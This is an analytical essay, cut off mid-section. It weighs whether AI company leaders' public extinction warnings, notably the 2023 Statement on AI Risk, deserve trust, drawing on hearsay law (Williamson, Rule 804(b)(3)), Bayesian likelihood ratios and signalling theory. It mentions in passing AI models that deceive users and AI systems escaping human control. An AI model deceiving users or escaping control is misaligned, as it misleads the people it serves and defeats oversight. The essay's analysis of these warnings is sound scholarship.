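# Statements against interest as a test of producers' warnings about their own products

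## What is the test, and what can it show?

A statement against interest is one so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would make it only if they believed it was true. Courts use the idea as a rule of evidence, and economists have a related theory of costly signals. The idea also applies to a producer's warning, in which a maker or seller, or one of its leaders, says publicly that its own product or industry is dangerous. Such a warning appears to hurt the business, which is a reason to take it seriously. But it can also bring hidden benefits, such as legal protection, publicity or favourable rules, which weaken that reason.

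The leaders of AI companies have supplied the most disputed recent example. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the chief executives of three of the companies that build the technology, but no leader of Meta signed.

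Those three run frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general AI models. Sam Altman leads OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Dario Amodei leads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and his sister Daniela, its president, also signed. Elon Musk, who owns the rival company xAI, has also warned of extinction.

Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher and president of the Signal Foundation, said of the signatories in Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*, "We'll know it isn't just theater when they quit their jobs." She added that they should unplug the data centres and stop AI development, which they were among the few people with the power to do. She compared them to a US president who puts out a statement asking somebody to please issue an executive order.

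She had a point about how little the signers risked. In March 2023 another open letter had called for a six-month pause in developing the strongest AI systems, and executives of the major AI companies had not supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). Altman had complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The May statement did not call for a pause, as a writer noted with some amusement in Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that it also did not specify the dangers, propose a remedy or make anyone responsible for one. Signing it committed Altman, Hassabis and Amodei to nothing. Any harm to them was to their reputations, and whether their reputations suffered at all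 is disputed.

Four explanations of such a warning compete:

- Sincere belief: the leaders think that the danger is real and want others to act on it.
- Liability protection: a company that has given a warning may be harder to sue when harm follows.
- Publicity: a product that could end the world must be a powerful one, and power interests buyers and investors.
- Regulatory advantage: a company that asks for rules may get a hand in writing them.

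Critics offered the last two explanations within hours. The Los Angeles Times quoted its columnist Brian Merchant, who had written in March that for someone in Altman's position "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI "serves your marketing strategy". It also quoted the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who suspected a link to the executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies such as Facebook had earlier asked for regulation and then taken part in the discussions about it. Whittaker's own explanation was similar. She thought that talk of future catastrophe drew attention away from AI's existing harms, such as lost jobs and invasions of privacy, for which legislators could write rules much sooner.

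None of these explanations excludes the others. A chief executive can fear the technology, enjoy the magazine covers, and have a general counsel who welcomes the disclosure. In a transcript on openparliament.ca, a researcher tells a Canadian parliamentary committee roughly that executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products, and that they are also scared of what they are building. Even the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who called the 2023 statement a form of bluffing, says in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* that the signatories, or most of them, mean well. So a critic who finds a hidden benefit has shown only that the warning would be less surprising from someone who didn't believe it, which matters but doesn't prove that the belief is missing.

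### The test as a likelihood ratio

The test compares how likely a producer would be to give the warning if the danger were real with how likely it would be to do so if the danger were not. The warning is evidence of danger to the extent that the first probability is higher than the second. A statement against interest is strong evidence because hardly anyone would make one that was false.

The arithmetic is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence, which Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, applied to speakers of differing reliability. Write D for "the danger is real" and W for "the producer warns". Then

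P(D given W) = P(W given D) × P(D) / [P(W given D) × P(D) + P(W given not D) × P(not D)]

The likelihood ratio is P(W given D) divided by P(W given not D). The warning should raise belief in the danger if the ratio is above one and leave it unchanged if the ratio is exactly one, however grave the wording.

In this illustration, whose figures are invented, a listener starts with a 20% belief that the danger is real. The producer would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not, so the ratio is 8. After a warning, the listener's belief should rise to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or 67%. If the producer also had hidden benefits from warning, it might warn with probability 0.6 even if there were no danger. The ratio would then fall to 1.33, and the listener's belief should rise only to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.48), or 25%. The warning loses nearly all its value as evidence, even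 though the producer is just as likely to warn of a real danger, because a false warning is now much more likely.

The same figures also determine how much evidence a producer's silence provides. If a producer would probably warn of a real danger, its silence is some evidence that there is none.

| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
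|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 67% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 25% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 20% | 20% |

Hidden benefits should also encourage producers to warn of real dangers, so both chances should rise. But the chance of a warning about a real danger is already 0.8, so it can't rise much. If it rose to 1 while the chance of a false warning stayed at 0.6, belief after a warning would be 29% instead of 25%.

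The signatures of three chief executives are somewhat stronger evidence than one signature, but much weaker evidence than three independent warnings would be. If the warnings were independent, each would multiply the listener's odds by its likelihood ratio. Three warnings with a ratio of 8 would raise a listener's probability from 20% to 99%, and three with a ratio of 1.33 would raise it from 20% to 37%. But Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* that the joint weight of several witnesses depends on how independent they are. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the same sentence, and they run competing businesses with much the same incentives.

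Arguments about AI warnings are mostly about the chance of a false warning, even when nobody estimates it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that he put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), commentators widely took his post as either a communications gaffe or deliberate fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. The likelihood ratio is high if the post was a gaffe, since it was then close to a true statement against interest, but near one if it was marketing. The post's wording fits both readings, so a listener has to look at what Hubinger and Anthropic stood to gain or lose.

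Collins and colleagues compare two models of an unreliable speaker, only one of which allows a warning to be evidence that a product is safe. In the model of Bovens and Hartmann, an unreliable speaker in effect flips a coin, so the listener learns nothing from what he says. In the model of Olsson and Angere, a speaker can also tend towards the opposite of the truth, like a used-car dealer whose praise for one car is a reason to buy the other. If a producer benefits from warning in hidden ways, that alone only makes its warnings less informative. A critic who treats an AI executive like the car dealer also has to show that companies are more likely to warn when their technology is harmless. This could be true, for example if firms with feeble products have the most need of hype, but a list of motives for warning doesn't show that it is.

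In both models, a listener who hears an implausible claim should trust the speaker less as well as believe the claim more. Suppose the listener gives the danger a 20% chance and thinks an executive is as likely to be reliable as not. On the coin-flipping model, one warning raises his belief in the danger to 43% and cuts his trust in the executive from 50% to 29%. Experiments by Collins and colleagues suggest that people do revise their trust in this direction. So someone who found extinction far-fetched will reasonably think less of the people who warned of it, while someone who already feared it will think better of them, which helps to explain why the debate gets so bitter.

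### Sincerity, accuracy and competence

For a real danger to lead to a warning, the speaker has to come to believe in the danger and then say so. Sincerity concerns the second step. A warning is sincere if the speaker believes it and accurate if it is true. Competence, the speaker's ability to form true beliefs on the subject, connects the two. Hahn and colleagues draw this distinction when they remark that, even with a duty to be truthful, people would still honestly interpret evidence differently and differ in expertise.

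The test of interest bears directly only on sincerity, which can severely limit what it shows about the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that a perfectly honest executive gives a warning if and only if he believes in the danger. He would come to believe in it with probability 0.7 if it were real and 0.5 if it were not, because the question is hard and he is inclined to worry. The ratio is 1.4, so a listener who starts at 20% should end at 26%. That is almost the same as the result for the producer with large hidden benefits, although this executive is entirely sincere.

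This limit applies to Whittaker's challenge. If Altman had resigned and shut down the data centres, few people would have doubted that he meant what he signed, but he could still have been wrong. Staying in the job also proves much less about sincerity than leaving would. A frightened person might stay because, as the Canadian witness put it, "if we don't do it, somebody else will". That may be a poor excuse, but people who sincerely believe it will behave just as Whittaker's insincere signatories would. Hinton, by contrast, had left Google shortly before he signed, saying that he wanted to be free to speak about the dangers.

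The leaders of AI companies have some basis for judging the risks of AI, since they see new models before the public does and employ many of the people who study how those models fail. But the 2023 statement is about systems that nobody had yet built, and skill in building a technology differs from skill in forecasting its effects on the world. The forecasts are rough. Axios reported that Hinton put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, Musk put it as high as 20%, and Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a broader outcome than extinction. Axios added that inside a laboratory, a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

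The age of these beliefs cuts both ways. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The passage appears in If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to a book that argues against racing to build superintelligence. Altman had no chatbot to sell in 2015, which counts in favour of his sincerity then. It also means that he did not get the belief from anything OpenAI later found out about its models, so his position as an insider adds less to it than one might think. (The supplement's writers quote the passage for a different purpose, as a contrast with his testimony to Congress in 2023, in which he left the threat out.)

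It is also hard to know exactly what the signatories sincerely believed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks that AI is very likely to kill everyone, signed too. He told Fast Company that the sentence sounds true both to people who think the problem is more or less under control and to people who expect extinction by default, "a tent large enough to include me". A signature is therefore compatible with almost any view of the size of the danger except that it is negligible. Even proof that Altman was sincere in May 2023 would not show whether he thought the risk was one in a hundred or one in three.

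### A self-serving claim may be true

Rejecting a claim because the speaker gains from it is a mistake that logic textbooks call the circumstantial ad hominem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of studies in which industrialists find that pollution from their own factories is within the law. Readers may dismiss the studies as self-serving, yet the studies may be sound. Likewise, whether AI companies make or lose money from warnings of extinction does not change how dangerous AI is.

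Yet ignoring the motive would be odd, and the literature does not recommend it. *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* reproduces a slide from a 2005 talk on climate change, according to which people with much to lose from a change of policy backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. Asked what he wanted the audience to conclude, the speaker answered that the critics "are not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth". The essay's writer later suggested to him by e-mail that people usually mean such a remark as a warning to scrutinise the opponent's argument very carefully, and the speaker replied that this was exactly his point. The essay considers this the normal and legitimate use of such a remark, which becomes a mistake only if someone offers it as proof that the position is wrong. The philosopher Douglas Walton, in a book that Scientific American discussed, similarly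 holds that attacks on a speaker are usually fallacious but can be legitimate when they are relevant to the point at issue.

A motive to warn raises the chance of a false warning, which lowers the likelihood ratio and so the weight of the statement. It has no effect on P(D), the belief the listener already held on other grounds. If the ratio falls to one, the listener should return to that belief, not to zero. In the illustration, a person who decides that AI executives would warn no matter what should still put the probability of danger at 20%. Dropping to 5% because the warnings are marketing would be a circumstantial ad hominem.

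Whether a speaker's motive matters also depends on what he has offered. If he asks to be believed on his word, his credibility is the evidence, so his interests are relevant. If he gives an argument, other people can check the premises and the inference without considering who he is. The 2023 statement is a 22-word assertion above a list of names, with no argument. Its force depends entirely on who signed it, so it was fair for critics to ask what Altman and the others stood to gain. But pointing to Altman's finances does not answer a technical case that an advanced system would escape human control. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* makes this point, saying that whether chief executives can raise money by talking about danger "can tell us a little about how much to trust the CEOs" and not much about the danger.

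In practice people find it hard to keep a speaker's motives apart from the merits of their arguments. Yap, in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, argues that biases, particularly unconscious ones, can make a personal attack seem effective even to listeners who recognise that it is irrelevant. Someone who has just heard that a warning is good for a company's share price may read the arguments for the warning with less patience than they deserve.

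## Why do courts trust statements against interest, and when do they not?

Judges have long had to consider a speaker's motives when deciding whether a statement is true, and they have written down how they do it. Their rules on statements against interest are part of hearsay law. Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove what the statement asserts. American federal courts generally exclude it because nobody put the speaker under oath, watched him speak or cross-examined him.

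In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor of the U.S. Supreme Court listed what can go wrong with such a statement. The person who made it, whom lawyers call the declarant, might be lying, might have misperceived the events or might remember them badly, and listeners might misunderstand his words. Courts make an exception for statements against interest mainly because the declarant is unlikely to be lying. O'Connor called it common sense that reasonable people, "even reasonable people who are not especially honest", tend not to incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying.

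The committee that drafted the federal rules thought that people do not make damaging statements "unless satisfied for good reason that they are true". This is a reason to expect accuracy as well as sincerity, since someone with a lot to lose has reason to check his facts. But he can check only what he is in a position to know. According to a legal encyclopedia quoted by the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *United States v. Lozado* (2015), the exception for statements against interest has always required firsthand knowledge. A drug courier knows whether there is cocaine in his car, but no executive has firsthand knowledge of an extinction that hasn't happened. The courts' reasons for trusting a confession therefore support the sincerity of his forecast more than its accuracy.

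### The elements of Rule 804(b)(3)

The hearsay exception for statements against interest, Rule 804(b)(3) of the U.S. *Federal Rules of Evidence*, applies only if the declarant is unavailable to testify. For example, he may be dead or too ill, have a privilege such as the right against self-incrimination, defy a court order to testify, or not remember, or the side that wants him may be unable to get him to court. Judges would rather hear him in person, but they accept the statement because otherwise they would lose the evidence. The heads of AI companies are alive and often give interviews. A court would want them to testify, and their answers to hard questions would likewise be better evidence for a listener outside court than a one-sentence declaration.

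Under the federal rule, a statement is against interest only if it threatens the declarant with large harm to his own money or property, to his claim against somebody else, or to his legal position, through civil or criminal liability. A salaried researcher who embarrasses his employer speaks against his own interest only so far as he risks his job or his shares. Harm to reputation is not on the federal list. The executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risked their reputations at most, and a federal judge would not count that risk.

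Courts judge whether the harm was serious enough by how a reasonable person in the declarant's position would have seen it. In *Lozado*, police in Denver found ten bullets in the car of Gregory Lozado, a convicted felon who could not lawfully have them. His brother-in-law, Novelle Farris, told investigators that the bullets were his own. Farris used illegal drugs, and federal law forbids drug users to possess ammunition, so he had admitted a crime. But prosecutors rarely bring that charge, and even Lozado's lawyer, an experienced criminal defender, had not known of it. The trial judge decided that a reasonable person in Farris's place would not have seen any danger in the admission, and the appeal judges upheld the decision. They quoted the legal scholar Bernard Jefferson, who wrote in 1944 that the statement gets its significance from the declarant's awareness that it is against his interest.

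When there is evidence of what the declarant actually thought, the Tenth Circuit relies on it instead of guessing what a reasonable person would have thought. The Sixth Circuit has required that the declarant actually knew the statement was against their interest, while the Ninth has treated the declarant's own fears as irrelevant. The Tenth Circuit's approach seems the right one for producers. A warning that badly hurts a company is not a statement against interest if the chief executive expected it to help. Critics who call the AI warnings marketing are claiming that the executives expected to benefit from them, and the best evidence of what the executives expected would be what they told colleagues and investors beforehand.

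Judges consider the harm a declarant could foresee when speaking, so an unforeseeable lawsuit does not turn an earlier remark into a statement against interest. Altman had little to gain or lose when he made his 2015 remark about superhuman machine intelligence. The remark was disinterested, which is a good reason to think it sincere, but it was not against his interest.

Finally, in a criminal case, a statement that exposes the declarant to criminal liability must be corroborated by circumstances that clearly indicate its trustworthiness. When the federal rules became law in 1975, this requirement applied only to defendants who wanted to use someone else's confession to clear themselves. The U.S. Supreme Court (2010) adopted an amendment that extended it to prosecutors from 1 December that year. The amendment's drafters wanted to assure both sides that "only reliable hearsay statements"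 would be admitted, as quoted in a memorandum in the Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2025).

Courts still disagreed about what could serve as corroboration. Some considered only the circumstances in which the declarant spoke and refused to look at independent evidence. Since 1 December 2024, federal judges have had to consider both, including evidence that undermines the statement. The drafting note on this change to the *Federal Rules of Evidence* mentions the timing and spontaneity of a confession, the declarant's likely motives, and evidence that places him near the crime. Farris also did badly on corroboration. He was a relative with a motive to help, he described grey casings when the ones in the car were brass, and he thought there were 40 to 50 bullets.

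An earlier *Proposed Amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, which never took effect, warned against counting the harm to the declarant twice. That harm is the reason his statement is considered at all, so it cannot also serve as corroboration. The amendment would have had judges examine, among other things, whether the declarant had repeated his statement consistently, even under different circumstances. This would be a useful check on a chief executive, who speaks to legislators, customers and investors and has different reasons to alarm or reassure each.

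New Jersey does not require statements against interest to be corroborated. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *2021-2023 Report of the Supreme Court Committee on the Rules of Evidence* (2023), the committee considered adding this requirement and overwhelmingly declined. It argued that jurors can judge such statements for themselves, and that an uncorroborated confession by someone else may be an accused person's only defence. Members who wanted the requirement feared that defendants would introduce false confessions that prosecutors would have little chance to challenge.

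### Which harms count

English judges originally treated a statement as against interest only if it could harm the speaker's money or property. The House of Lords settled this rule in the Sussex Peerage case of 1844 (summarised in Pellegrino 2019, *Facially Exculpatory Yet Inherently Incriminating*). A clergyman, who had since died, had told his son that he had performed a marriage that broke the Royal Marriages Act. The Lords refused to consider the statement because it was not against his financial interest. Judges of the time feared that a witness might invent a confession or truthfully report a false one.

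The U.S. Supreme Court relied on that case in *Donnelly v. United States* (1913), when it upheld the exclusion of another man's confession to the murder for which Donnelly had been tried. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in dissent that "no other statement is so much against interest as a confession of murder". Sixty years later, in *Chambers v. Mississippi* (1973), the Court held that, on the facts of that case, excluding confessions that might have cleared the accused violated his right to due process. The drafters of the federal rules called the old limit "indefensible in logic" and added criminal liability to the list of interests that a statement could be against. In later revisions they also required corroboration, and Congress supplied the final wording of that requirement. The 2024 note to the *Federal Rules of Evidence* records that a House committee observed in 1974 that the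 new standard would change the result in cases like *Donnelly*, where independent evidence had supported the confession.

Some states recognize more kinds of interest than the federal rule does. H2O's *803(24): Statements Against Interest* reproduces a state rule that also counts a statement likely to make the declarant an object of "hatred, ridicule, or disgrace", and New Jersey counts harm to a declarant's "social interest".

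A warning of extinction would have its best chance of qualifying under these state rules. People who find the idea far-fetched may ridicule anyone who voices it, and a chief executive who says that his own product may kill everyone also invites the question of why he is making it. But the ridicule probably shrinks as more eminent people say the same thing, so a chief executive who signs such a statement alongside two rivals and two Turing Award winners takes a fairly small risk.

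### *Williamson* and the mixed confession

A deputy sheriff stopped Reginald Harris's rental car and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in two suitcases in the boot. Harris told a federal drug agent that he had got it from a Cuban in Fort Lauderdale, that it belonged to a man named Fredel Williamson, and that he was to leave it in a particular dumpster that night. When the agent prepared to stage the delivery, Harris admitted that he had lied about the Cuban and the dumpster. He now said he was taking the cocaine to Atlanta for Williamson, who had been driving ahead of him in another car, had turned round and had seen the police at the open boot. He said he had lied because he was afraid of Williamson.

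Harris would not let the agent record him and would not sign anything. He later refused to testify at Williamson's trial, despite a grant of immunity and a court order. The trial judge let the agent tell the jury what Harris had said, and the jury convicted Williamson.

The Court had to decide whether "statement" meant a whole narrative or a single remark. Under the first reading, everything Harris had said could be admitted, because taken together it plainly damaged him. The Court chose the second, which required each remark to be damaging by itself. "One of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth," O'Connor wrote, and she thought truth that incriminates the speaker especially persuasive. Harris had done this in his first interview, where the parts that did not incriminate him turned out to be false.

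O'Connor thought Harris's remark that he knew there was cocaine in the suitcase would clearly qualify, because it gave up his only possible defence. Naming Williamson did Harris little harm. It might even have helped him, since minor members of a conspiracy often get shorter sentences, especially if they help to catch the leaders. The justices sent the case back for a lower court to examine the confession remark by remark. They added that context can make a remark damaging. For example, a speaker who says "Sam and I went to Joe's house" implicates himself in a conspiracy if he knows that the police suspect Sam and Joe of one.

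The justices agreed on the outcome but split over how much of the confession to trust. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, with three colleagues, would have trusted none of it. Police had caught Harris with enough cocaine for a minimum of 12 years in prison, so a denial was unlikely to work. His admissions added almost nothing to the case against him, and he tried to shift most of the blame to Williamson. Anthony Kennedy, with two colleagues, thought the majority too strict. He pointed out that if a man had confessed "I robbed the store alone", the majority's rule would let the defendant on trial for the robbery use only the first four words. Kennedy would have admitted neutral remarks that accompany a damaging one, but excluded those too self-serving to be reliable. He would have excluded everything if the declarant had a significant motive to win favourable treatment. The Colorado Supreme Court has taken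 much the same approach.

A chief executive might say that his product is dangerous, that it is more powerful than anything before it, and that his company is the responsible one and should therefore build it. A salesman would call almost any product powerful. The claim to be responsible is self-praise, and it implies that his rivals are reckless, much as Harris made Williamson out to be the more important offender. Under *Williamson*, only the claim of danger can earn trust, and only if making it was likely to harm his interests. Kennedy's more generous approach would also exclude the other two claims, because they are self-serving, but it would admit neutral details, such as when the company's engineers first noticed the problem.

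In warnings about AI, the damaging part is hard to separate from the self-serving part. A carmaker can admit that its brakes fail without praising the engine. But forecasts of catastrophe usually depend on the system being extremely capable, so an executive who says that his technology could end humanity is also saying that it can do a great deal. Ginsburg's objection to Harris's statement, that the two parts were too closely intertwined, seems to fit this kind of warning well. It fits much less well when a company admits that its model deceives users or that its safety tests missed something, because the company is then admitting a defect without praising the product.

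Executives also tend to attach an excuse to their warnings. Several courts have held that a man who says he shot someone in self-defence has not spoken against his interest, since the defence would clear him. Pellegrino argues that they are wrong, because the man has conceded that he was there and fired the gun, and he can hardly claim afterwards that the police have the wrong person. The AI executive's equivalent excuse is that if his company doesn't build the technology, somebody else will. On Pellegrino's reasoning, he has still given something up by speaking, because he can't easily claim later that nobody foresaw the harm. The courts Pellegrino criticises would reply that the excuse may be the whole reason for speaking.

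### A party's own words

Lawyers distinguish statements against interest from a party's own statements used against it. Under Rule 801(d)(2), someone who sues a company may offer as evidence what its chief executive said on its behalf, or what an employee said about matters within his job, and the law does not classify this as hearsay. The speaker does not have to be unavailable to testify, and the statement need not have hurt anyone when it was made. Justia's *Rule 803* reproduces a drafters' note explaining that the old name for such statements, "admissions", was confusing because the speaker may have admitted nothing.

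So if a judge let a plaintiff use Altman's warnings in a case against OpenAI, that would not mean the judge had found them credible or against the speaker's interest. The rule covers only statements that an opponent offers against a party, so a company could not use it to present its own warnings as evidence that they were true. Whether a warning can protect the company in such a lawsuit is a separate matter of securities and product-liability law.

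### False confessions

The problem with the doctrine is that people sometimes confess to serious crimes they did not commit. The rule's critics knew this from the start, and the New Jersey Supreme Court committee's report records their fears that people would confess falsely to shift blame, save others, curry favour with the authorities or become notorious. A treatise that the Tenth Circuit quoted in *Lozado* refers to the danger from "liars, crackpots and publicity seekers". A publicity seeker wants the notoriety that would deter most people from confessing, and critics of AI executives have a similar motive in mind.

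DNA testing later showed that false confessions were not limited to a few eccentrics. In a 2010 article that Pellegrino cites, the law professor Brandon Garrett reported that DNA tests had cleared more than 250 convicted people in the United States, over forty of whom had falsely confessed to rapes and murders. All but two of the false confessors he studied had given the police rich and accurate details of the crime, which they could hardly have known unless someone had told them. Garrett thought the police had most likely done so.

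These figures come from people whom courts had wrongly convicted, so they do not show how often confessions are false, which nobody knows. A confession to murder may still be far more likely from a guilty person than from an innocent one, and so have a high likelihood ratio. But the ratio is lower than Holmes seems to have assumed, and it depends on how much pressure the suspect was under.

A suspect who confesses to end an interrogation may be serving his immediate interest in relief, even though the confession harms him in the long run. A warning from an AI company can follow the same pattern, since it brings attention immediately, while strict laws or lawsuits may come years later or never. Details make a confession convincing, but in Garrett's cases they came from someone other than the confessor. Similarly, an executive's vivid description of how an AI system could escape control is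 weak evidence of inside knowledge when he could have taken it from published work.

Despite this, Pellegrino expects federal courts to keep applying the rule, though he acknowledges that growing awareness of false confessions may eventually lead Congress to reconsider it. For now, corroboration is the main safeguard.

### What a producer's warning would have to satisfy

A judge who lets a statement in has decided only that the jury may hear it, and jurors remain free to disbelieve it. With that limit, a producer's warning would deserve the trust that courts give to a statement against interest if it met these conditions:

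- The speaker expected the warning to hurt him when he gave it. Harm that he did not foresee does not count.
- The expected harm was serious and concrete, such as lost income or legal liability. The wider state rules would add public disgrace.
- The damaging remark stands alone, and listeners give no extra credit to claims of power or responsibility that come with it.
- The warning conceded something that the public did not already know or could not easily have found out.
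- The speaker was not seeking favourable treatment from the people he addressed, and nobody had promised him protection from the consequences.
- He had firsthand knowledge of the danger.
- Independent evidence supports the warning, and listeners have also weighed the evidence against it.

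## When is a warning a costly signal rather than cheap talk?

Courts consider how much a statement was likely to hurt the person who made it. Economists who study signals ask whether it would have hurt a liar more than an honest speaker. A warning may cost a company a lot of money and still be no evidence of what its chief executive believes, if an executive who thought the product harmless would also have found the warning worth the expense.

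### Spence's job market

The standard model of signalling is about education. An employer can't see how able job applicants are, but can see how long they studied. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how education could reveal ability even if it taught people nothing useful.

In Spence's numerical example, less able workers produce 1 and abler workers produce 2, and employers pay people what they expect them to produce. A unit of education costs a less able worker 1 and an abler worker 0.5, in money or effort. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. An abler worker who gets 1.5 units ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, more than the 1 he would earn without them. A less able worker who did the same would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 he would earn without them. Only the abler workers get the education, so the employers' expectations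 are correct.

If employers asked for only 0.8 units, a less able worker would end up with 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 by studying. Everybody would then study, and employers couldn't use the qualification to tell the two groups apart. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates them. LSE's lecture notes *Signaling and Screening* (2009) give the general condition that the signal must cost less for more productive people.

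A signal can also work when it costs everybody the same, if people with the hidden quality gain more by sending it, because what matters is the cost net of gains. The web forum LessWrong's *Signaling* page quotes a definition by the blogger Yvain that covers both cases, in which a signal is an action "more likely or less costly if the information is true". The first half of that definition is the likelihood ratio again, and Spence's model explains where a high ratio might come from.

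### Does an honest signal have to be wasteful?

Biologists have argued for half a century about whether signals are honest because they burden the animals that send them. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail is a handicap because it makes the bird easier to catch. A peacock that survives with a large tail must therefore be fit, so the peahen can trust the signal. Other biologists were sceptical until Alan Grafen published mathematical models in 1990 that he said vindicated Zahavi. The "handicap principle" then became the usual explanation of honest signals among animals, and social scientists borrowed it.

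In *The Handicap Principle* (2020), Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó argued that Grafen's models don't support Zahavi's original idea that waste itself keeps signals honest. The models support a different idea that Zahavi published in 1977, in which each male puts as much into display as his condition allows. Natural selection then favours efficient use of resources, and a strong male's large tail may be only a small drain on him. Penn and Számadó also pointed to later theoretical work showing that costs to honest signallers are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. A signal can be honest at little cost if cheating would be costly. Part of the quarrel is about the word "handicap", which many biologists had used for any signal that weak animals find harder to produce.

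Penn and Számadó's side agrees with Spence on this question, and their view counts against the common practice of judging executives by whether they make a visible sacrifice. Meredith Whittaker applied that test when she said that the signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction should prove themselves by quitting their jobs. On Penn and Számadó's view, an honest executive's warning can be informative even if he loses nothing by giving it, as long as a dishonest executive would have lost by giving it. Whittaker could fairly reply that anybody can see a resignation, but nobody can observe what an imaginary liar would have lost.

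### A warning with a hidden benefit

The following illustration, whose figures are invented, applies the same reasoning to producers. A warning costs the speaker c, for example in lost sales. It brings him a hidden benefit b, such as publicity, whether or not he believes what he says. A speaker who believes in the danger also gains v if others act on the warning, because he wants them to prevent a harm that he expects. So a warning is worth b − c to a non-believer and b + v − c to a believer. Each speaks only if the result is positive, and therefore only believers warn when

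b < c < b + v

Let c be 5 and v be 4.

| Hidden benefit (b) | Non-believer's net gain | Believer's net gain | Who warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4.5 | −0.5 | Nobody |
| 3 | −2 | 2 | Only believers |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | Everybody |

The warning costs 5 in every row, but it is informative only in the middle row. At b = 6, a listener learns nothing about the speaker's beliefs from the warning, even though the believer is sincere and bears the cost.

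The result in the first row is less obvious. With almost no hidden benefit, even the believer keeps quiet, because a warning would cost him more than he expects it to achieve. Some hidden benefit can therefore make honest warnings possible without making them worthless as evidence. A critic who discovers that a warning brought an AI company publicity has shown that b is positive, but to discredit the warning he has to argue that b was larger than c, and critics seldom try to estimate either.

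An executive who fears extinction may still have a small v, even though his own life is at stake, because v is what he gains from this particular warning, and one more signature may barely change what governments do. His v also depends on whether people listen. If they have decided to ignore all such warnings, v falls to zero, and at b = 3 the believer loses 2 by speaking. He therefore stays silent, and the listeners never learn that they would have been right to trust him.

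A non-believer may also want people to act on the warning, for instance because new rules would burden his rivals. His gain from those rules belongs in b, since it doesn't depend on the danger being real. Calls for regulation are therefore hard to interpret, because a believer and a non-believer can both ask for the same law and benefit from it.

Listeners rarely know b. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 70% chance that b is 3 and a 30% chance that it is 6. A believer will warn in either case, but a non-believer will warn only if b is 6, so the warning is about 3.3 times as likely from a believer. Suppose also that the listener starts with a 20% belief that the danger is real, and that the speaker is the executive described earlier, who would come to believe in the danger with probability 0.7 if it were real and 0.5 if it were not. The warning raises the listener's confidence that the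 executive believes what he says from 54% to 80%, but it raises the listener's belief in the danger only from 20% to 23%.

### When the warning costs nothing

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defines cheap talk as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. By this definition, the 2023 statement on extinction was cheap talk, apart from any reputational cost to the signatories.

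Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that the credibility of cheap talk depends on whether the speaker would want the listener to act differently if the facts were different. They reject both the assumption that cheap talk is always believed if believing it would benefit everyone and the assumption that it is never credible, each of which economists have sometimes made. A hiker who tells her companion that the left path is flooded is credible, because she has to walk with him. A car dealer who says that every car on the lot is a bargain isn't, because he wants the customer to buy one whether or not it is a bargain.

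A lecture in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* adds that every game of this kind has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which listeners ignore the messages and speakers therefore have no reason to make them informative. This is the only equilibrium in some games, such as those where the speaker always wants the listener to take the same action. Critics who call AI warnings marketing are in effect describing such a game. Talk can be informative if the speaker's and listener's preferences partly agree, and the lecture observes that this happens more often than one might think.

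Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how informative cheap talk can be in a 1982 paper that founded the field. In their model, an expert knows the state of the world and a listener decides how to respond. To apply the model to warnings, suppose the danger is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The listener wants a response that matches the danger exactly, while the expert always wants one that is 0.1 stronger.

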